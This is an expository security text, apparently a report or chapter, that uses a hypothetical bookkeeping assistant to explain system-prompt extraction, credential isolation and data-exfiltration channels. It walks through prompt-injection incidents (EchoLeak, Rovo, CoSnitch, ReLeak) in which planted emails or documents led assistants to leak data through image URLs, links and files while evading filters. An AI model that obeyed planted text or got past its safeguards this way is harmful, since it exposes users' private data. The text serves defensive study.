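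OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who learns the limit may try to get around it, but OWASP considers the real fault to be that the application leaves such checks to the model. If the bank's payment software enforced the limit, knowing the number would not let anyone exceed it.

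The 2026 edition renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure because tool definitions, retrieved policy text and other unseen parts of the context can leak too. According to Invicti, OWASP treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective. Leaked rules help an attacker write a more precise injection, and leaked tool definitions show which actions are worth attempting.

The severity of a leak ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden context contains. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose prompt tells it to send users with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker extracts the code and poses as a premium customer. This attack would fail, even if the prompt leaked, if the software looked up each user's tier in the account records. A bank key in the prompt is much worse, because anyone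 who reads it can use it without exploiting another weakness in the application.

### The Claude Fable 5.2 prompt

Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and published a 31,881-character system prompt. According to 凤凰网, Pliny posted a 953,659-character file on GitHub a little over two hours after the launch. About 196,000 of those characters are rules on behaviour, memory and safety, 330,000 define 128 tools, and 428,000 make up 44 skill manuals, which are instructions for jobs such as booking a restaurant by phone.

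The extracted file is 29.9 times as long as the published prompt, but that ratio exaggerates how much Anthropic left out. Without the tools and manuals, the extracted rules are about six times as long. The comparison may also mix two products. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page covers the core prompts for its website and phone apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic does not publish those for Claude Code, which 凤凰网 names as the product Pliny broke.

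A model can also invent text when someone asks for its prompt, and a character count wouldn't show this. Still, large unpublished sections are plausible. Willison asked the previous model, Fable 5.1, about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from a separate block after the core prompt. The extracted files have also grown with the number of tools. The file for Fable 5 had 120,000 characters and 18 tools. For Fable 5.1, 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reported more than 275,000 characters and 46 tools.

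The Fable 5.2 file exposed in detail what the assistant can do and when it refuses. 凤凰网's description of the file mentions no credentials, customer data or model weights. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* similarly found no public evidence that anyone had entered Anthropic's servers or read other users' conversations in the earlier extraction. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it had said that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it does not intend to prevent it.

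How much an attacker gains from knowing the hidden instructions depends on what enforces each rule. 凤凰网 reports that commands for deleting files on a user's computer return an error until the user approves them. Knowing this doesn't help an attacker avoid the error. Under another rule, Claude must refuse money transfers even if the user authorises them. If only the model's training enforces that rule, an attacker can study its exact wording and look for a request that gets around it.

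### Whether hiding the rules helps

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, argues for hiding an assistant's instructions. Attackers often start by asking harmless questions about an assistant's tools, roles and refusals, then use the answers to design an attack for that assistant. In research on more than 170 assistants, Meiri's team at Akamai saw assistants resist direct requests for sensitive data but still give away these details. Akamai has a commercial interest here, since it is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, but the reasoning is sound. An attacker who doesn't know that a bookkeeping assistant can export a ledger has to spend time finding out.

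How much time depends on the defence. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that extracts prompts by choosing among 28 methods, such as role play, requests for a translation and false claims of authority. It scores each method as

*r* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *r* is the method's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it and *N* is the number of attempts in total. The second term favours methods it has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring. With 20 attempts per model, it met the researchers' standard for success on all 41 commercial models they tested. Closed models took 4.8 turns of conversation on average, and versions fine-tuned by hobbyists took 1.3.

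The figure of 41 out of 41 is weaker than it looks because Zheng and colleagues did not have the true prompts. They counted an extraction as successful if different methods produced similar text, but a model can repeat the same made-up text, and about a quarter of the models named the wrong company as their developer. Better evidence comes from Claude Code, then running on Claude Opus 4.5. It disclosed its own 6,973-token instructions on request, then persuaded its subagents, the helper models it delegates work to, to disclose theirs. The researchers found that one subagent's prompt closely matched the meaning of a copy that others had recovered from the program's code.

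They also tested defences on four models whose prompts they knew. An instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0 per cent, and a description of the known attack methods reduced it by 18.4 per cent. A deployer can do better by hiding part of the output. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well when prompts are longer and more structured, and when the attacker sees less of what the model writes. However, the Fable 5.2 file suggests that a prompt's length alone does little to delay a skilled attacker.

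The case for publishing system prompts is that outsiders can check what a deployer tells its model to do. Willison compared versions of Anthropic's prompt and noticed that the company had added a ban on reproducing song lyrics within days of news that music publishers were suing it. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, pointed out that the new prompt dropped the Fable 5 instruction telling Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig could only guess at the reason, but outsiders could not have found the deletion without both versions.

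The bookkeeping company's clients have a similar interest in knowing when the assistant asks for approval and what it refuses to do. But publishing the prompt would also help attackers. If they know that payments above $1,000 need approval, they can send bills for $990. The company could publish the rule without the amount, as long as it assumes that a patient client will find the amount anyway. Even a company that never publishes its prompt benefits from writing it as if it were public, because this forces the company to enforce important limits in software.

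### Keeping keys out of the context

OWASP advises keeping credentials in systems that the model does not access directly. One such system is a credential broker, a program separate from the model. The model proposes an action without a key, and the broker adds the key after the harness has checked the call. The model does not need the key, so removing it from the context does not make the model less capable.

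Suppose the furniture maker has connected its bank account to the bookkeeping company's service. The bank issued a long-lived master credential, which the bookkeeping company keeps in a vault, an encrypted store that only the broker can read. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's $1,250 bill.

| Step | What happens | Who holds a credential, besides the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes a call to pay $1,250 to the timber supplier | Vault |
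| 2 | The harness checks the call, adds the firm's identity from the clerk's login and passes it to the broker | Vault |
| 3 | The broker confirms that the call came from the harness and fetches the firm's master credential | Vault and broker |
| 4 | The broker exchanges the master credential for a token that works for five minutes and only for this payment | Vault and broker |
| 5 | The broker adds the token to the request and sends it to the bank's fixed address | Vault and broker |
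| 6 | The bank checks the token, makes the payment and replies with a reference number | Vault and broker |
| 7 | The broker deletes its copies and returns only the result and the reference number | Vault |
| 8 | The harness adds these to the context, and the model tells the clerk | Vault |

The firm's identity comes from the clerk's login, so text in an invoice cannot make the broker fetch another client's credential. The broker also supplies the bank's address. If the model could supply it, a planted instruction could send the request, including the token, to a server the attacker controls.

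If the token leaked, a thief would have only five minutes to use it, and could use it only for a payment the firm was already making. The master credential leaves the vault and the broker only when it is sent to the bank.

The broker does not check whether a payment should be made. If a planted instruction makes the model try to pay a fraudster and the harness allows the call, the broker will add a valid token to it. But the attacker cannot take the key and use it to make payments from another computer or after the firm has switched the assistant off.

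### Placeholders and redaction

Sometimes the model has to write something that refers to a secret, such as a Python script that logs in to the firm's accounting database. The harness can give the model a placeholder, such as DB_PASSWORD_1, instead of the real password. A proxy, a program that all the script's network traffic passes through, then replaces the placeholder with the password in outgoing requests. The proxy should do this only in the login field of a request to that database. If it replaced the placeholder everywhere, an attacker could get the password by telling the assistant to email "DB_PASSWORD_1" to an outside address.

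Placeholders can also stand for private data, as $AMOUNT stood for the reader's answer in the dual-model pattern. The model can then match two invoices from ACCOUNT_7 without seeing the account number.

Secrets can still enter by accident, such as when a clerk pastes a password into the chat or a supplier leaves one in a spreadsheet. The harness may then copy it into logs and saved notes that last for years. Software can scan text for known key formats before storing it, but it will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. If a live credential turns up, the company should cancel it as well as delete it, since nobody can be sure who has read it.

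OWASP's *Input threats* suggests that deployers can log the tool's name, the identity behind the call, the target and whether a person approved it, and keep only a summary or a hash of the values. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. Equal account numbers give equal hashes, so an engineer can tell that two payments went to the same place. A plain hash protects an eight-digit account number poorly, though, because a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this.

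Memory is harder, because the assistant needs some of what it stores. The Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig examined treats salaries, account balances, debts and invoices for a person's own work as sensitive, but allows Claude to store rent payments, bills and the name of someone's bank. Those rules are sensible for a general assistant, but a bookkeeping assistant would need different ones because it works with invoices and balances. It could look them up in the ledger each time instead of saving them in notes.

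### Planted marker strings

A deployer can also add a marker, often called a canary, to hidden text to detect when it leaks. The bookkeeping company generates a long random string, puts it in the system prompt and has ordinary software search every reply, outgoing email and tool call for it. A string with 128 random bits will practically never appear by chance, so a match means the text has leaked. Using a different marker for each client firm also shows whose context the text came from.

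A prompt can leak without producing a match, because an attacker can ask for a translation, a summary or everything except the odd-looking string. The subagent prompt that Zheng and colleagues recovered had the same meaning as the original but different wording, and a paraphrase like that may not include a marker.

A decoy credential can expose some thefts that a filter misses. The company places a fake bank key where only an intruder would look, and the broker or the bank raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. A thief may encode the key to get it past a filter, but has to decode it before trying it. There is no alarm if the thief never tries the key, and any alarm comes after the leak.

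### What these measures cost

If each credential exchange takes a fifth of a second and the assistant pays 50 bills, the clerk waits ten seconds longer. The broker could reuse one token for the whole run, but that token would have to permit all 50 payments and last longer, so it would be more valuable to a thief.

A bigger worry is that the broker can reach the bank credentials of all 500 client firms. Someone who breaks into it gains far more than someone who fools the model during one clerk's session, and if it stops working, nobody gets paid. But the broker is a small program with a narrow job and never has to interpret an invoice, so the company can test and guard it more thoroughly than a language model. The company can also run separate brokers for groups of clients, though that means more systems to maintain.

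Redaction can remove details the assistant needs. If a supplier asks whether the firm paid the account ending in 4471 or the one ending in 4417, a model given only ACCOUNT_7 cannot answer. Software outside the model can compare the numbers and return yes or no, but somebody has to foresee the question and write that function.

Hashing log entries also hides information from engineers. When a payment goes to the wrong account, the hashes show that the account number was wrong but not whether the model swapped two digits or copied the number from a forged invoice. The company could keep full records in a separate encrypted store, open them only for an investigation and delete them after a few weeks, but those records would need as much protection as the ledger.

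## Closing the routes by which data leaves

The bookkeeping assistant can pay bills without holding the bank key, but it has to read the ledger to answer questions about it. If planted text takes over the model while the ledger is in its context, the ledger stays private only if the model has no way to pass it to the attacker. A deployer can close the routes to the attacker without having to recognise the planted text.

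### What counts as an outbound channel

An outbound channel is anything that the model can influence and an outsider can observe. Sending an email is one example. Fetching a web page is another, because the request sends the full address to the server that hosts the page, and the model may have written private data into that address. If the address ends in `?balance=84210`, whoever runs the server can read the balance in its log, even if the page does not exist.

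| Channel | What an outsider can observe | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | The text and attachments | A tool call |
| Web fetch | The full address | A tool call |
| Search query | The query, if the outsider runs the site that receives it | A tool call |
| Shared file | The contents | A tool call that changes who may open the file |
| Link in an answer | The full address | A click by the user |
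| Image in an answer | The full address | The user's browser, as it displays the answer |
| Ordinary business action | Whether and when it happened | A payment, an order or a reply |

Images are more dangerous than links because the user doesn't have to click. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and one line of Markdown can make the browser load an image from any address. The browser sends that request itself, so a harness that checks only tool calls will miss it. If each address held 2,000 characters of data, 20 tiny images could carry a 40,000-character ledger.

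No deployer can completely close the last channel in the table, because a supplier will always learn whether the firm has paid. But a single payment reveals very little, so it is more urgent to close the channels that can carry free text.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. His reasoning amounts to a short argument:

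1. An attacker can instruct the model only if text the attacker controls reaches it.
2. The model can give away only data it can access.
3. The attacker receives the data only if some channel carries it out.

Theft by indirect injection requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. This is true however often the model follows injected instructions, which makes it more useful for planning than an attack success rate. It doesn't prevent accidental leaks, because an assistant that never reads untrusted content could still email the ledger to the wrong accountant.

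The bookkeeping assistant has to read strangers' invoices and the firm's own books to do its job, so the outbound channel is the easiest of the three to restrict. Willison lists 17 data thefts that researchers demonstrated between April 2023 and June 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, mostly by blocking the outbound channel.

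Nobody does this for users who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to add one tool that reads private files and another that posts to the web. A single tool can also be enough to leak data. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could propose public changes that contained the private code.

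The bookkeeping company could instead divide the work between two sessions, one that reads the inbox but cannot send anything and another that sends email but cannot read the inbox. This prevents theft as long as nothing an attacker wrote passes from the first session to the second. For example, if the first session saved a note from an attacker's email giving a new address for the auditors, the second could use it and send the attacker data meant for them.

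### The Rule of Two and some hard cases

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, builds on the trifecta. Without supervision, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check. "Changes state" covers deleting a file, making a payment or editing a record, so the rule extends to harm that involves no theft.

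| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant delete the firm's invoices, though it cannot send anything out | Does not apply, because no data leaves | Requires supervision (A, B and C) |
| A forum post makes an assistant with no private data publish abuse on a public website | Does not apply | Allows it (A and C) |
| A forged invoice makes a read-only assistant tell the clerk that a supplier has changed banks | Does not apply | Allows it (A and B) |

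The deleted invoices show the advantage of Meta's wider rule, but the other two cases show that an agent with only two of the rule's properties can still do damage. In the last case, the clerk makes the fraudulent payment, so the assistant doesn't need the ability to act.

Meta's rule also requires more supervision. Entering an invoice in the ledger changes state, so the furniture maker's weekly run has all three properties even if the assistant can't send email. Having the clerk approve every entry would remove most of the assistant's benefit. The fixed program described earlier, which pays only accounts already in the records, is a better way to satisfy the rule because it is a reliable check that doesn't need the clerk's approval.

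Both rules work only if someone has listed every channel. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how web page previews in Microsoft's Copilot assistants could send data out, a flaw Microsoft has since patched. A reviewer could easily count a preview as part of the display and conclude that the assistant had no external communication.

### Restricting where requests can go

A deployer can stop the chat window from loading outside images in two ways. A filter can delete image addresses from the model's answer before it reaches the browser, or the web page can set a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The filter fails if the browser recognises an image notation that the filter doesn't. The policy avoids this problem because the browser applies it to the request for the image, however the address was written. Users lose logos and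 charts hosted elsewhere, which is a small loss for bookkeeping.

The harness can apply a similar list to web fetches. The bookkeeping assistant may need to reach only the bank, the tax office and the accounting database, so the harness can return an error for any other address. The same restriction would make a research assistant almost useless.

OpenAI uses a different test for general browsing, which it describes in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A crawler, a program that collects public web pages, records their addresses in an index without access to any user's conversations. If the exact address the agent is about to fetch is already in the index, the model did not make it up from this user's data, and the agent may fetch it. The same address with the firm's balance added would not be in the index. The software must repeat the test whenever a page redirects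 to another address.

Even if an assistant can open only addresses in a public index, its choice among them can carry information. An attacker could publish 37 pages, one for each letter, each digit and the space, and wait for the crawler to index them. A planted instruction could then make the assistant open them in the order that spells out the data. Each fetch carries one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). An eight-digit account number takes only eight fetches, but a ledger of 40,000 characters takes 40,000, so even a generous limit on fetches would protect most of the ledger. Allowing only indexed addresses also blocks some legitimate pages, such as a supplier's private link to one customer's invoice, which no public index should contain.

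Recipient lists serve the same purpose for email. A list works only if it covers every tool that can deliver text to a person. If the email tool checks recipients against the firm's contacts but the calendar tool can invite anyone, an attacker can have the assistant send the ledger in the description of a meeting invitation. File sharing and automatic forwarding rules need the same check.

### Asking the user, or switching features off

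In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In one attack on ChatGPT, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails. According to OpenAI, input classifiers usually miss such messages.

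The guidance therefore focuses on limiting the damage. In ChatGPT, a protection called Safe Url is meant to detect requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources.

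Safe Url lets users keep every feature but sometimes asks them whether to send data to a site. OpenAI says this is rare because the model's training makes it refuse most attacks first. However, a clerk who would refuse to send the firm's payroll to an unfamiliar site may approve sending a customer number, assuming that the site needs it.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026 for people at high risk of attack, takes that decision away from the user. ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request reaches an outside server. At launch, the mode removed images from answers and switched off deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. Users lose up-to-date pages and much of the assistant's ability to work alone. Administrators can still allow connected apps, and an app that posts where outsiders can read would give data a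 way out again. Lockdown Mode also does not stop a sentence planted in a document from making an answer wrong.

For a company director handling a merger, the added protection may be worth giving up live browsing. The furniture maker's clerk needs few websites, so a short list of allowed destinations gives similar protection with less loss of function.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, which the victim did not have to open or click. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, the software retrieved the email along with other material. The researchers had made retrieval more likely by dividing the email into sections that looked like guides to common office topics,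 such as leave and onboarding. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent that information out when it requested the image.

The attack got past three controls. A classifier screened incoming mail for injections, but the email's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative Markdown notation that the browser still rendered. The content security policy allowed images only from listed sites, almost all of them Microsoft's. The browser enforced this policy correctly, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the data to Teams, and Teams passed it to the attacker.

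Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

### Rovo and CoSnitch

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's products, including the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo for help organising Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and opens it. If the user returns to the chat later, they see only the suggested ticket changes.

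Administrators could disable Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but this did not stop the attack because the tool for opening search results stayed active and would open any address the model composed. An administrator could have found this flaw by switching web search off and asking Rovo to open a harmless test page. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave attackers another way to extract data. PromptArmor told Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

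Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's genuine website, and the link carried a prompt that Copilot ran immediately. Because the attacker's prompt arrived as a user message, ranking user messages above documents would not have helped. The prompt could tell Copilot to send data from the session to the attacker's server, including data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them.

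Copilot refused some of the researchers' requests, but it explained each refusal, and the researchers used the explanations to get around its safeguards. They also found that when Copilot summarised a malicious web page, the page could plant instructions in its memory that remained even after the victim changed passwords. The planted instructions could do harm without sending any data out.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft learned of the flaws in December 2025 and fixed them on its servers in mid-August 2026. Microsoft did not disclose what it changed, and TechRadar guessed that Copilot now explains less about its safeguards. That would make the next flaw harder to find but wouldn't close an outbound channel.

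### ReLeak

The EchoLeak team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, examined Microsoft 365 Copilot again a year later. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks in *ReLeak*. Each began with an unread email, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them. The table combines details from Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

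| Way out | How the data reached the attacker | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requested the image through Bing, whose servers contacted the attacker's server | 15 November |
| Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing followed a link in the saved file | 11 November |
| Python code that Copilot ran | The code sent the data directly, despite the sandbox's network restrictions | 17 September |

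The generated file would have been an easy channel to overlook, because saving a report to the company's own storage looks like an internal action and a check on Copilot's answer would not examine what happened to the file afterwards. In tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. To close this channel, a deployer has to remove outside links from generated files or stop the background software from following them.

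The sandbox failure contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which, Antipov notes, guaranteed no network traffic into or out of such environments. Deployers can test such a guarantee by running code in the sandbox that tries to contact a server they control.

A one-click attack called SearchLeak had already used Bing as a relay in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data the attack could steal. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had patched the flaw that month. The ReLeak team reported the flaws it found between 29 July and 20 August, so the June patch evidently left another route through Bing open, and closing that route took at least 87 days.

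Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak, and Microsoft's fixes required nothing from customers. But Faisal quotes the researchers as saying "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The researchers had AI agents generate test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can automate their search in the same way. Closing reported routes one at a time is a weak strategy when the product keeps gaining features that can open new ones.

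### When an attacker can read a trusted destination

Deployers usually choose the sites on a destination list by who owns them. Data sent to Teams and Bing did not stay with Microsoft, even though both seemed safe to allow because Microsoft owns them. For each site on the list, the deployer needs to know who can read the data that arrives there, and whether the service will forward a request to an address contained in that request.

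Shared services cause a similar problem even if they forward nothing. The image policy in EchoLeak allowed every site under sharepoint.com, where any Microsoft customer, including an attacker, can have pages. An early version of the attack used the attacker's own SharePoint site as a relay, although the victim had to accept an invitation first. If the bookkeeping company lets its assistant save files to an online storage service, it should let the assistant save only to the furniture maker's own folder.

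Restricting the address may not be enough, because many services use the same address for every customer and identify each customer by their key. A planted instruction could include the attacker's key, so the upload would go to the permitted service but end up in the attacker's account. The credential broker can prevent this by rejecting any request that already contains a key and adding the furniture maker's key to the rest.

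An email to the timber supplier's hijacked mailbox would pass every check on the address, so the email tool should also limit what each contact may receive. It could let the supplier receive payment confirmations and answers about the supplier's own invoices, but refuse to attach the ledger.

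## Deciding what the assistant may do with its tools

A permission rule stops the email tool from sending the ledger to the timber supplier. Deployers need such rules for every tool, including those that send nothing outside the firm, because an assistant can also do harm by deleting a year of invoices or paying the same bill twice.

### Permission, capability and intent

A capability is what the software makes possible. The bookkeeping assistant can pay anyone with a bank account because the harness gives it a payment tool. A permission is a rule about which uses of that capability the firm allows, and intent is what the clerk wants. Suppose the clerk wants the timber bill paid once and the assistant pays it twice. The second payment goes against the clerk's intent, but it is within the assistant's capability, and it is also within its permissions if the rules require only that the timber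 supplier be an approved payee.

Software can check a tool call against a rule, but it can infer the user's intent only from their words, which are often vague. Deployers therefore try to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its current task needs. An assistant summarising an inbox needs only to read mail. If an email contains an instruction to pay someone, the payment tool should reject the call, whatever the model writes.

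### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

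*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares agents that obey planted text to confused deputies, which are programs tricked into misusing their authority. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a timber supplier's invoice to steal from the furniture maker that receives it. The attacker cannot log in to the furniture maker's ledger, but the assistant can. To catch the theft, the software has to check what the assistant is asking for and on whose authority. Better passwords would not help, because the request comes from a legitimate account.

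### Excess functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency covers excess functions, permissions and autonomy, which need different remedies. An assistant has excess functions if it holds tools its job does not require. For example, the bookkeeping company might install an email package that can also delete mailboxes, and the remedy is to remove that function from the tool list. An assistant has excess permissions if a tool it needs has more access than the job requires, such as a search tool whose database login can also change the ledger. The remedy is a read-only login. An assistant has excess autonomy if it takes consequential steps, such as paying a new supplier, without anyone checking them.

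Maccherone, the critic of fixed controls, told ReversingLabs that he doubts this risk deserves its third place on the list. He argues that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps, so "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". This may be a good argument for letting a repair agent work freely on a test copy of some software, but it doesn't justify letting a bookkeeping assistant delete mailboxes. In the same article, Hayes wants credentials that reach only what the agent needs, expire quickly and can be revoked. He says that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, the result is a minor logged event rather than a breach.

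### Acting with the clerk's rights

The easiest way to connect an assistant to a ledger is through a service account, a single login that can open every client's books. Every request then reaches the ledger under the same name, so the ledger cannot apply different rules to different people. A safer design passes along the identity of the clerk using the assistant with each call, so that the ledger applies that clerk's permissions.

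The clerk's rights are still more than most tasks need. A clerk may be able to delete invoices and change suppliers' bank details, and an assistant that only enters invoices should do neither. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets a person hand over part of what they can do:

1. The assistant's software sends the clerk to the accounting service's login page with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as `invoices.read`.
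2. The clerk logs in there, so the assistant never receives the password, and agrees to the list.
3. The service issues an access token that covers those scopes for a limited time.
4. The credential broker attaches the token to each call, and the service refuses any call outside the scopes.

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for tools that run on remote servers. Since a revision in June 2025, it has required each server to reject tokens issued for a different service and has barred servers from passing on a client's token. Without the first rule, a malicious calendar tool could use the token it received to access the ledger. The Frontier Model Forum says the protocol lets users allow or restrict tools for each task and grant one-time access to sensitive information. It cautions that the security of these controls depends on how carefully developers implement them.

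Permissions can also expire when the task ends. The furniture maker's assistant could get permission to make payments when the clerk starts the weekly run, and lose it when the run ends. If the assistant read a malicious email on any other day, it would have no payment tool for the attacker to misuse. The Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and points out a drawback for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Somebody has to grant the permission again each time, or the firm has to leave it in place. For the weekly run, the harness could grant the payment permission automatically on a schedule, but only to the fixed program that pays listed suppliers.

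### A policy for payments

Scopes are usually too coarse for payments. A scope called `payments.create` would allow a payment of any size to anyone, so the harness also has to check the values in each call. The furniture maker might adopt this policy:

```
tool: bank.pay
allow if:
    payee is in the firm's supplier list
    account equals the account on that list
    amount is at most $5,000
    amount plus today's earlier payments is at most $20,000
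otherwise: refuse
```

The harness applies the policy after the model writes a call and before the broker adds a credential. Suppose the firm has paid out $6,000 today. The assistant pays the timber supplier's bill of $1,250. It then tries to pay a second bill of $990, which an attacker has forged in the supplier's name with a different account number.

| Check | $1,250 to the account ending 4471 | $990 to the account ending 9020 |
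|---|---|---|
| Payee is on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Account matches the list | Yes | No |
| Amount is at most $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Day's total is at most $20,000 | Yes, $7,250 | Yes, $8,240 |
| Result | Harness makes the payment | Harness refuses and tells the model why |

The policy would also refuse the $125,000 payment that results from missing a decimal point. But it would allow the assistant to pay the $1,250 bill twice, or to pay an inflated bill of $4,900 from a listed supplier. Genuine new suppliers would have to wait for payment until somebody adds them to the list.

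Progent, the tool that checks calls against rules written by a language model, tests only the arguments that a rule mentions. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that a rule limiting the amount of a transfer but not the recipient therefore allows transfers to anyone. The bookkeeping company should test its policies with calls that ought to fail as well as calls that ought to succeed.

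### Policies written for each request

A fixed policy has to allow everything the assistant's job might involve. Progent can be stricter because it writes a new policy for each user request. Before any tool runs, a language model reads the request and the tool descriptions and lists the permitted tools, with limits on their arguments. An ordinary program then checks each call against the list. These checks are deterministic, but the policy can be wrong if the model misreads the request. In a small test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent finished far fewer tasks.

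Progent's own software writes the policy once per session, so the policy may not suit the user's next task. Fei and colleagues ran 60 sessions with two tasks each. With the first policy still in force, the agent completed the second task in 7 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Progent can also revise its policy after reading tool results, but this lets outside text influence the rules. When a forged notice from a landlord gave the wrong account number, the revised policy permitted a payment to that account in 8 of 80 sessions.

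*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that asks the user to confirm its rules before the first tool runs. The software then checks the commands, file paths and network destinations in each call. It refuses the whole call if any part is on a blocked list, runs the call if every part is on an allowed list, and otherwise asks the user to decide. It also asks the user about commands that look disguised, such as those containing base64.

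Zhao and colleagues report that ClawGuard stopped every attack on AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks when used with five recent models. Without ClawGuard, those models resisted at least 92.78 per cent of the attacks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested ClawGuard with two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and between 4.3 and 7.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The recent models' own resistance probably explains much of ClawGuard's perfect score.

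### Suggesting an action and authorising it

A policy written in advance cannot specify a file that has not been found yet. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent needs the file's identifier from the search result, but that result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to a stranger. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents SARA, a system that lets outside text suggest either action but requires the authority for each to come from a source other than that text.

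SARA first turns the user's request into a contract, which lists the permitted kinds of action, their targets and any values the user gave. A separate model call, the probe, then reads each tool result without seeing the user's task and notes whether the text urges an action. An email address in a signature counts as ordinary data, whereas "forward the report to this address" makes the probe record the address together with the action. From then on, every call with real side effects has to pass three checks:

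- The action and its target fall within the contract.
- Any object the call depends on came from an earlier call that SARA permitted and that succeeded.
- Each argument comes from the user, from such an earlier result or from a safe default.

Once the probe has recorded an address, only the user's own request can make it acceptable, even if the address turns up again in a later search.

The table compares SARA with CaMeL and with an undefended agent. "Tasks" means the percentage completed when there was no attack.

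| Model and benchmark | Attacks succeed, no defence | With CaMeL | With SARA | Tasks, no defence | With CaMeL | With SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 72.5 | 40.9 | 66.7 |
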